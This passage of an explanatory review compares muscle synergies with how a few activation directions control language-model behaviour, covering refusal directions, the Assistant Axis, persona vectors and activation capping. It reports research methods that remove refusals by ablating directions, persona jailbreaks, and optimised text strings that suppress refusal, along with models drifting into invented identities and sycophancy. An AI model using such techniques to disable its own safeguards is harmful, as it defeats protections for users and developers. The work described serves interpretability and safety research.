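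The first component explained about 81 per cent of the variance in a shin muscle, 75 per cent in a hand muscle, 56 per cent in a thigh muscle and 54 per cent in a pair of thigh muscles that work together. The first component's correlation with the force was between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 for the second. It was also much more consistent from one attempt to the next. Cabral and colleagues conclude that a single shared input to the motor neurons dominates the control of force in these tasks.

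However, the experiment's design makes a single component likely. The volunteers held a fixed posture and controlled only how hard they pushed, and the analysis smoothed away all but the slowest changes in firing. A correlation of about 0.5 also leaves most of the variation in force unexplained, which the researchers attribute partly to noise and to the nonlinear behaviour of muscles and tendons. They say their experiment cannot determine whether the shared input reflects fixed wiring or the demands of the task. The finding mostly concerns motor units within one muscle, so it offers little evidence about groupings across a whole limb.

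In *Exploring Synergies in Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Cubillos, Kelberman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder, a program that predicts movement from recorded signals, works better with synergies than with raw data. They reasoned that it might if the nervous system controls movement through synergies. Two monkeys moved their index finger separately from their other three fingers while electrodes recorded from the motor cortex. In one monkey, the team also recorded seven channels of forearm muscle activity.

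Synergies compressed the data well. Three muscle synergies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the seven muscle channels. Decoders could reach 95 per cent of their best performance with the brain data reduced by an average factor of 3.4 and the muscle data by a factor of 1.75. Accuracy rose as the team added synergies, but it never exceeded that of decoders that used all the data.

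This is weaker evidence against synergies than it may seem. A principal component is a weighted sum of the original signals, so a linear decoder given every signal can already do anything that one given only the components can. Reducing the data can help only if it removes noise that would make the decoder less accurate. The study shows that there was little such noise to remove, or that the discarded dimensions also contained useful information.

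Cubillos and colleagues also tested generalisation, which bears more directly on control. They trained decoders on the ordinary task and tested them after bending the monkey's wrist by 23 degrees, adding a spring that resisted the fingers, or both. If the nervous system reused synergies as stable building blocks in every condition, decoders based on them should have generalised better to the changed conditions. They did not, although the team could run this test on only one monkey on a single day.

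## The case that a few directions control behaviour

The best-known evidence that a few directions control a language model concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one such direction in each of 13 openly available chat models. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The models came from five families, had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and had gone through two kinds of safety training, so the result does not depend on one developer's method.

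The effect of removing the direction is the stronger evidence, because a model with several independent mechanisms for refusal should have kept refusing. Later studies dispute whether one dimension is enough for refusal. Even if it is, refusing or answering is a simple choice, so finding a single direction for it reveals little about how a model controls richer behaviour. Character is a harder test, because the same model can write as a patient tutor, a pirate or a ghost.

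### A map of characters

A language model first trains on a large body of text, learning to continue the words of many kinds of speakers. Fine-tuning then teaches it to write by default as a helpful AI assistant, one of many characters, or personas, that it can adopt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dimensions it takes to tell a model's personas apart in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

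The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. They wrote five instructions for playing each role and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it at all. The researchers discarded the last group. For each of the other two, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the answers to get what they call a role vector, so one role could have two vectors.

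Every role answered the same questions, so the averaging cancels much of the answers' subject matter and leaves mostly the character. Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the role vectors and repeated the procedure with 240 character traits in place of roles.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | Components for 70% of the variance among traits |
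|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These are small numbers for models whose activations have thousands of coordinates. They would be larger at the stricter thresholds that muscle researchers use. The analysis also began with averages, which vary in fewer ways than single answers. The count differs almost fivefold between models.

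The first component is more impressive than the number of components because it is similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. The team measured how closely each role vector lined up with the component in each model, then correlated the results between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair, although a different company had trained each model. The later components agree less. On the second, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either is below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to theirs. The evidence for a shared control therefore covers only one dimension.

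That dimension appears to measure how much the model resembles its default self. When the models answered without playing a role, their average activation lay near one end of the first component, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other leading components, it lay well inside the range. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles.

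Other groups have found similar compression with different materials. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed a model's representations of 385 traits and found that two components explained 59 per cent of the variance, while the third explained less than 10 per cent. The first two resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgements of trait words. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) calculated the effective rank of eight persona directions, a measure of how many independent directions a set of vectors uses. The effective rank was between 1.85 and 3.74, both in models trained to reason step by step and in an ordinary one.

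### The same axis before fine-tuning

A stored control should exist before the behaviour that uses it, and there is some evidence that the Assistant Axis does. Lu and colleagues took role-playing answers written by the fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, ran them through the base model (the version before fine-tuning), and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the fine-tuned model. This suggests that the base model already distinguished the characters in much the same way, but not that it used the distinction when generating text, since the fine-tuned model had written the answers.

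Lu and colleagues steered base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from fine-tuned models to their activations, then had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful professions, and away from religious callings. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that fine-tuning later added further associations, such as being an AI.

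### Pushing a model along the axis

To test whether the axis controls character, the team told the fine-tuned models to play roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked them who they were. Without steering, the models usually took the role while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three more likely to adopt another identity. When asked where it came from, Qwen playing an economist normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but after steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives and Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, while Llama split evenly between the two. With stronger steering, the models produced mystical, theatrical prose.

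Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, significantly reduced harmful answers to one kind of jailbreak, in which the user instructs the model to play a character who would give such answers. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65 to 89 per cent of the time, across 1,100 prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the harmful question alone. In most cases the steered model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, which suggests that the axis does more than trigger refusals.

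Models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position. A command in the synergy model behaves the same way, although Lu and colleagues do not make the comparison.

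Position on the axis still leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained. When the team put a model into a role and then asked a harmful question, the correlation between its position and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

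It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the most capable models. Lu and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models and switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual persona. Drift therefore also occurs in newer models and in coding, where Lu and colleagues saw little of it. But the study assessed what the models wrote, so it cannot show whether movement along an axis caused the drift.

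*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) adds two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the stored results that attention draws on by about 15 per cent along the axis, but only for the model's own earlier answers. They asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The model's current character apparently depended partly on its past position on the axis.

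The other experiment complicates that interpretation, because holding the model near the Assistant end while it wrote had almost no effect on its position while it read the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the same direction represents the user while the model reads those messages. If so, the direction sets the model's character only while the model is writing, and a measurement taken while it is reading the user's messages would describe the user instead.

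### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every activation, including those that were already normal, and can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore devised activation capping, which intervenes only when the amount along the axis falls below a set floor. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of h along v, and τ is the floor. With the earlier example of h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 2.6. If the floor is 2, the bracket is positive, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the floor is 4, the minimum is −1.4, so the rule adds 1.4v and gives (3.84, 2.12), which has exactly 4 along the axis. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same in both cases.

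Capping only partly resembles the optimal feedback controller in motor control, because it applies a fixed limit without calculating which deviations will do harm.

The team set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions on the axis across 912,000 answers, both in and out of character. This was close to the average for the default Assistant. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama. With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, though a summary by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings improved them slightly.

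The preserved capabilities are the more informative part of this result. If the axis were closely linked to everything else the model does, limiting it in many layers at once should have damaged the answers to ordinary questions. Harm did fall, but a 60 per cent cut from the original rates would still leave harmful answers to between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks, many times the rate without a jailbreak. The team also chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

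### The axis in other languages

If the axis is a general control, it should also appear when the conversation switches language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis again from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the original finding does not depend on the full list of roles.

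In the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains little of this, since two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886. Similarity was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, but Chinese was only at 0.62 despite its abundance of text. A floor calibrated in English also fails in all 30 languages, because the model's normal, unprovoked state already lay below it and capping would interfere with ordinary answers.

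The steering results point towards a single control, despite this apparently strong evidence against one. Yoo and colleagues tried a persona jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51 per cent of the harmful requests, and strong steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 23 per cent. The choice of axis made little difference. When they steered away from the Assistant, the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one. Axes that differ a good deal can evidently have almost the same effect, perhaps because each combines a common control with a language-specific part that has little influence on harmful answers.

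### Directions for single traits

A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as flattery or rudeness. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers questions under each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard answers that fail on either score, average the first model's activations for each prompt, and take the difference between the two averages as the vector.

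Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the training of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of the first stage of training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final forms, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Traits developed at different rates: evil levelled off early, and humour had barely appeared by the end. The team compared the vectors with random and shuffled directions to check that the effect came from the trait. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results.

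Beckmann and Butlin call these vectors "gateway features" to explain why they have such broad effects. In their account, the weights already contain many ways of continuing a conversation, including contradictory ones, and the position along a persona vector determines which are active. They point out that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the direction selects among later computations. This resembles a synergy, except that the elements are whole chains of computation, which nobody has listed.

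A single direction does not always give clean control of a single trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that steering a model against the sycophancy vector raised the rate of warranted pushback against users only from 16 to 20 per cent. A direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39 per cent, although unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1 to 5 per cent. Removing flattery and adding good judgement evidently needed separate directions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract some traits, and concluded that persona vectors are more useful for describing what training has produced than for adjusting traits. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how researchers construct the vector.

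### Watching and limiting changes during training

Developers can also use persona vectors while fine-tuning a model. If the average activation along the sycophancy vector rises during fine-tuning, the model is probably becoming more sycophantic, and developers can notice this before users do. They can use the vectors to find and remove training examples that would push the model towards an unwanted trait. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen's team could predict and control the character changes that narrow fine-tuning caused, including the broad malice that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

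They also give a reason why directions in the activations should be related to changes in the weights. A simple low-rank update can learn to add the same vector to every activation. If that vector lies along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering.

Preventative steering takes advantage of this. Suppose fitting the training examples requires an average of 5 along the sycophancy vector, and the model's activations average 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust the weights to supply the missing 4. If the developers add 4 along the vector throughout fine-tuning, the weights don't need to change to supply it. When the developers stop adding it, the model should return to 1 but keep whatever else it learned from the examples.

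In practice, preventative steering works only partly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, the models then showed the trait in 89 to 100 per cent of their answers. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy fell to between 28 and 76 per cent, and hallucination only to between 70 and 95 per cent. The models' general knowledge and coherence hardly changed.

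The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it was not meant to control. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, after fine-tuning on the hallucination examples.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
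|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination examples had weakened the models' refusals and that the steering mostly prevented this. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied between tests. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, a vector that changes refusal more than its own trait is a poor candidate for a dedicated control. It behaves more like a synergy that also drives muscles used in another movement, which is still low-dimensional control but is hard to use precisely.

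### How a nudge travels through the layers

Steering experiments compare inputs with outputs. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, modelled what happens in between. They treated the layers as steps in time and followed the activation of the last token in a prompt while holding the other tokens fixed. For a small enough nudge to that activation, the change after each layer is approximately a fixed linear function of the change before it.

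Such a matrix is large, because the activations of GPT-2-large, the biggest model they tested, have 1,280 coordinates. Nettasinghe and Joseph replaced it with a much smaller one that tracks only 32 directions at each layer. The first is the direction for the concept they wanted to control, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. They chose the other 31 by calculating where nudges along that direction tend to spread. The change then follows

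r(next layer) = A r(this layer) + B u

where r lists the 32 amounts, u is the size of any new nudge, and A and B are tables that they estimated for each prompt.

They multiplied the tables together to predict how much a nudge at any layer would change the concept's final score. To test the predictions, they nudged the real model at each layer in turn, on different prompts from those used to build the tables. The figures below are the correlations between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over ten tasks. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely they agree on the ranking of the layers.

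| Model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The predictions improve with model size and are almost perfect in the largest model. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that larger models may have more stable responses and cleaner concept directions, but they have not shown that this is the cause. The trend is based on three models from one old family, nearly all the improvement comes between the middle-sized model and the largest, and some tasks do not follow it.

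The small model can also be used to calculate how to spread a nudge over several layers with the least effort, measured as the sum of the squared nudges. Suppose a nudge of 1 changes the final score by 1 at an early layer and by 3 at a later one, and the goal is a total change of 1. Nudges of 0.1 and 0.3 achieve this with an effort of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Equal nudges of 0.25 take an effort of 0.125, and nudging only the early layer takes an effort of 1. In GPT-2-large, the calculated schedule matched or beat every alternative. Equal nudges at all layers often took two to five times as much effort, and nudging only the last layer frequently took ten times as much. The calculation has the same form as the optimal controller's in the two-finger example.

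The experiment supports the claim that later layers respond predictably to a nudge along a direction, which synergy-like control requires. It does not show that the model has 32 controls. In any linear system, a nudge that starts in one direction occupies just one direction at each later layer. The small model needs more than one because nudges can start at different layers and travel somewhat differently in different prompts. Like the linear formula for the force at a person's hand, the small model is accurate only near the state where researchers measured it, and Nettasinghe and Joseph make no claim about large changes.

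### How much of the activation the persona directions cover

Persona directions could control a model's behaviour even if they account for a minority of the variation in its activations, although a low share seems to weaken the case. In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues took 18,777 answers from ordinary chats and measured how much of the variation in the activations lay within the persona components. The share ranged from 19.4 to 33.6 per cent across the three models, whereas muscle researchers usually keep enough synergies to explain at least 80 per cent of a recording.

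A pattern can vary little and still matter a great deal, so that conclusion does not follow. In the two-finger example, the pattern that set the total force accounted for only 7 per cent of the variance. A model's activations also have to represent the topic, the grammar and the next words, which differ from one chat to another. Lu and colleagues expect most of the remaining variation to be of this kind. The persona should vary little in ordinary chats because the model is nearly always the Assistant, but it can still control behaviour.

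The share, a fifth of the variance, is also larger than chance would produce. Even several hundred random directions in a space of several thousand coordinates would hold only about a tenth of the variance on average. The paper does not give the number of components alongside this figure, and the result would be far more striking with four components than with four hundred.

The figure does limit the scope of the claim. Muscle synergies are supposed to generate nearly all the muscle activity in a movement, but the persona components could generate at most a minority of what happens inside a language model. They might therefore control how, and how readily, the model answers, while other directions determine what it says. It would be wrong to describe the whole model in terms of four, eight or 19 controls.

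Intervention is better evidence than variance about whether the persona components control character. Steering and capping show that changing the amount along one component changes character, at least in part, but they don't show that everything outside the components is irrelevant to it. To test that, researchers could take a model answering as a tutor and replace only its persona components with those from an answer as a pirate. They could then keep the tutor's persona components and replace everything else. If the components control character, the model should answer as a pirate after the first swap and as a tutor after the second.

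## The case for many directions and curved surfaces

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another. This always gives exactly one direction at a given layer and token, so it cannot show whether other directions would work as well. Researchers who have searched for others have found many. Some concepts also lie along curves, which no single direction can follow.

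### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started with a random direction and scored it on whether ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and whether adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The score fell if ablation changed the model's answers to harmless requests. They adjusted the direction in small steps to improve the score, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

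In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised directions removed refusals about as well as ablating the averaged ones, and did less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the averaged direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. The averaged direction apparently mixes refusal with something else that the model uses.

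The team then looked for whole families of directions. A concept cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

and the N directions b are at right angles to one another. Every r in the cone must control refusal. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues excluded negative amounts because these could work against refusal. To build a cone, they repeatedly sampled directions from inside it, scored them as before, and adjusted the b's to improve the scores.

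Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time, the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. This happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since an activation has 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-weight Qwen and only 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one.

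The synergy model also generates a cone, because the commands to muscle synergies cannot be negative. Wollschläger and colleagues do not draw this parallel, and it is only partial. Different combinations of muscle synergies push the hand in different directions, whereas every combination in a refusal cone has the same result. In that respect, a refusal cone is more like the set of postures that leave the hand in place.

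The directions in a cone are not fully interchangeable, however. For each prompt, the team sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the one that best removed refusal. They also made the same number of attempts with a single direction, relying on the model's random choice of words for variety. With few attempts, varying the direction worked better, which suggests that different directions suit different prompts. With many attempts, the random choice of words mattered more.

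### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the amount along the other unchanged in the same activation. But it can change that amount in later layers, because those layers can connect the two directions. Suppose an activation has 2 units along direction r and 1 unit along direction v, and the next layer adds the amount along r to the amount along v. The amount along v becomes 3. If a researcher ablates r first, the next layer has nothing to add and the amount along v stays at 1.

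Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

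They added this requirement to the optimisation and found several refusal directions one after another, each independent of the averaged direction and of all the earlier ones. Ablating any one of them produced more harmful answers than ablating a random direction, though the directions found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together became more effective with each direction added, and ablating four or more was more effective than ablating the averaged direction. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

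A direction found by optimisation might be one that the model never uses. To test this, the team searched for strings of text that, when added to a harmful prompt, would reduce the activations' component along the first independent direction. The strings did so, and the model then gave harmful answers 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when the team ablated the direction. Text can therefore change this component, although people would not normally write such strings.

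The main weakness, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge, is that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers. They had produced those answers with the averaged direction, so the search may have favoured variations on a known mechanism.

### Judging harm and refusing

Stronger evidence for separate controls comes from directions that have different effects. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in Qwen 2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests that it was going to accept clustered with harmless ones.

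Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two. The team therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

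The result for the harmfulness direction is clear, but the result for the refusal direction is ambiguous. A reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to promote words that express refusal in the given context. "No" could be such a word, so the steering might have made the model answer "No" even if it had come to represent the request as harmful.

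*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem. Researchers asked reasoning models to classify a request. Models steered away from compliance replied that they could not assist, while models steered away from perceiving harm replied that the request was safe. We would expect this difference if the two interventions act on separate controls.

Biologists use the term degeneracy for different elements that do the same job in one context and diverge in others. The harmfulness and refusal directions fit this description, since both make a model refuse ordinary requests but affect its answers to questions about harm differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the two can also diverge without steering, since some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In Qwen 2, a detector that read the harmfulness representation was 75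 per cent accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same separation and trains models to couple the two directions.

Harmfulness may itself involve several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction differed between categories of risk, such as different kinds of crime, while the refusal direction was more consistent. Recognising that a question has no answer appears to be another separate judgement. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) built a ten-dimensional subspace from unanswerable questions and found that, in two models, it contained 2.0 to 3.4 per cent of the safety-refusal direction's squared length. The figure for a random direction would be 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, so the overlap is real but small. These results suggest that a model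 makes many separate judgements about a request, and that some of them feed into a more uniform mechanism for refusing.

### How many directions it takes to control refusal

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured the smallest number of directions that controls refusal reliably. They took k directions at a time and calculated a success score S(k), which is the share of responses that both showed the intended behaviour and remained coherent. When they added the directions, the intended behaviour was refusal, and when they ablated them it was the absence of refusal. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if

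S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k is less than t

S(k) ≈ S(t) when k is t or more

for both addition and ablation. If one, two, three and five directions scored 40, 70, 90 and 90 per cent on both tests, for example, the dimensionality would be three.

They tested two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first was the refusal of harmful requests that comes from safety training, which they studied by comparing activations on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The second, which they call refusal in general contexts, included cases such as a model declining to explain nuclear fission because it was instructed to refuse everything. To study this kind, they paired each of 200 harmless questions with a refusal and a helpful answer, then compared the activations at the end of the two responses.

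Each pair gave one difference between activations. The team extracted one, two, three or five directions from the 200 differences in three ways: principal component analysis, a close relative of it that does not subtract the average first, and a clustering method that uses the average of each cluster. With a single cluster, the clustering method gives the same averaged direction that Arditi and colleagues used. To test addition, the team used 50 harmless questions. To test ablation, they used four sets of 50 prompts:

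- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models. Adding it produced nearly as many refusals as adding a larger set of directions, and ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the model had instructions to refuse them. Clustering and the uncentred method found directions that worked in both models, but ordinary principal component analysis did so only in Qwen, not in Llama.

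Five directions were not enough for general refusal in either model. In Llama, adding directions from the clustering method had little further effect after the third, and even ablating five did not suppress refusal on any of the four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation affected refusal but also made the responses much less coherent, perhaps because the directions overlapped with more general abilities. Ablating the directions for safety refusal hardly suppressed general refusal in either model.

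The result for safety refusal is compatible with the five-dimensional cones because the two studies measured different things. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed at once, while the dimension of a cone describes how many different directions would each be enough alone. A behaviour with a five-dimensional cone can therefore have a steering dimensionality of one. Wang and colleagues found that different directions gave similar control, and they regard this as consistent with the cones.

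The result for general refusal shows that the team's directions were inadequate, but it doesn't show that six or ten would have worked. The dimensionality could be higher than five, or the method could have picked poor directions. The team also extracted the directions for the two kinds of refusal differently, taking one set from the ends of prompts and the other from the ends of finished responses. The activation at the end of a refusal may reflect what the model has just written more than what made it refuse. A model that refuses because of an instruction is also obeying that instruction, so stopping the refusal may require disrupting the model's ability to obey.

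Wang and colleagues note that they tested only refusal in two models and do not know what causes the difference between the two kinds. Both models are small, and neither reasons at length before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a version of Llama trained to reason, so the finding of a single direction may not hold for such models. The number of directions may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse, since Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced one small model's refusal directions to its training.

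### Concepts that lie on curves

All of these methods add or remove straight directions, but some concepts are not laid out in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point for each day of the week. These points formed a loop in the order of the days, with Sunday next to Monday, and they fitted a smooth curve through them.

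They did the same with the model's outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and spreads much of the rest over nearby days, so the outputs also form a loop. Distances between days along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between activations had a lower correlation with those output distances, 0.89.

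In an idealised version, the seven days are equally spaced around a circle with a radius of 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre of the circle and not really near any day. Its distance from the days ranges from 0.81 for Tuesday and Wednesday to 1.22 for Saturday. The midpoint of the route around the circle, through Tuesday and Wednesday, is only 0.45 from each of those two days.

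Wurgaft and colleagues tested both routes by replacing the model's activation with 50 successive points along each. The most probable answer moved through the days in order on the curved route, but on the straight route probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which the team calls "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight route, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

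The team ran the same tests with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The last two columns of the table show how far the model's outputs along each route strayed from its normal ones (lower is better).

| Concept | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match with output distances, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, curved route | Departure from normal outputs, straight route |
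|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The distance correlations for days differ only modestly, so the steering results are stronger evidence. The team also worked backwards, searching for activations that would shift the outputs smoothly from one day to another. The path they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. The curve therefore matters for how the model produces its answers.

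Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar problem with quantities. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. The activations for different averages lay on a curve. The team tried to change only the average by steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700. Halfway along, the predictions had roughly the right average but far too much spread. Following the curve preserved the spread much better.

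These results are stronger evidence against the idea that controls are straight than against the idea that they are few. A loop spans at least two straight directions, but movement along it has only one degree of freedom. In bodies, too, the postures that keep a pointer in place form a curved surface. Sarfati and colleagues found that linear classifiers relied mostly on a few main directions to read the average from the activations, even though the activations lay on a strongly curved surface.

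A curved surface can also allow control of more than one variable. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model long sequences of words that followed random paths around an invented five-by-five grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the predicted horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one, and moving along the other did the reverse.

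Nobody has shown that refusal or personality has this kind of structure. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts they have yet to test. Days and ages have a known order, which the team used to fit the curves, and each question's answer is a member of that sequence. No obvious sequence runs from compliance to refusal, and the relevant output is a whole response instead of one word.

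### Dictionaries with more entries than coordinates

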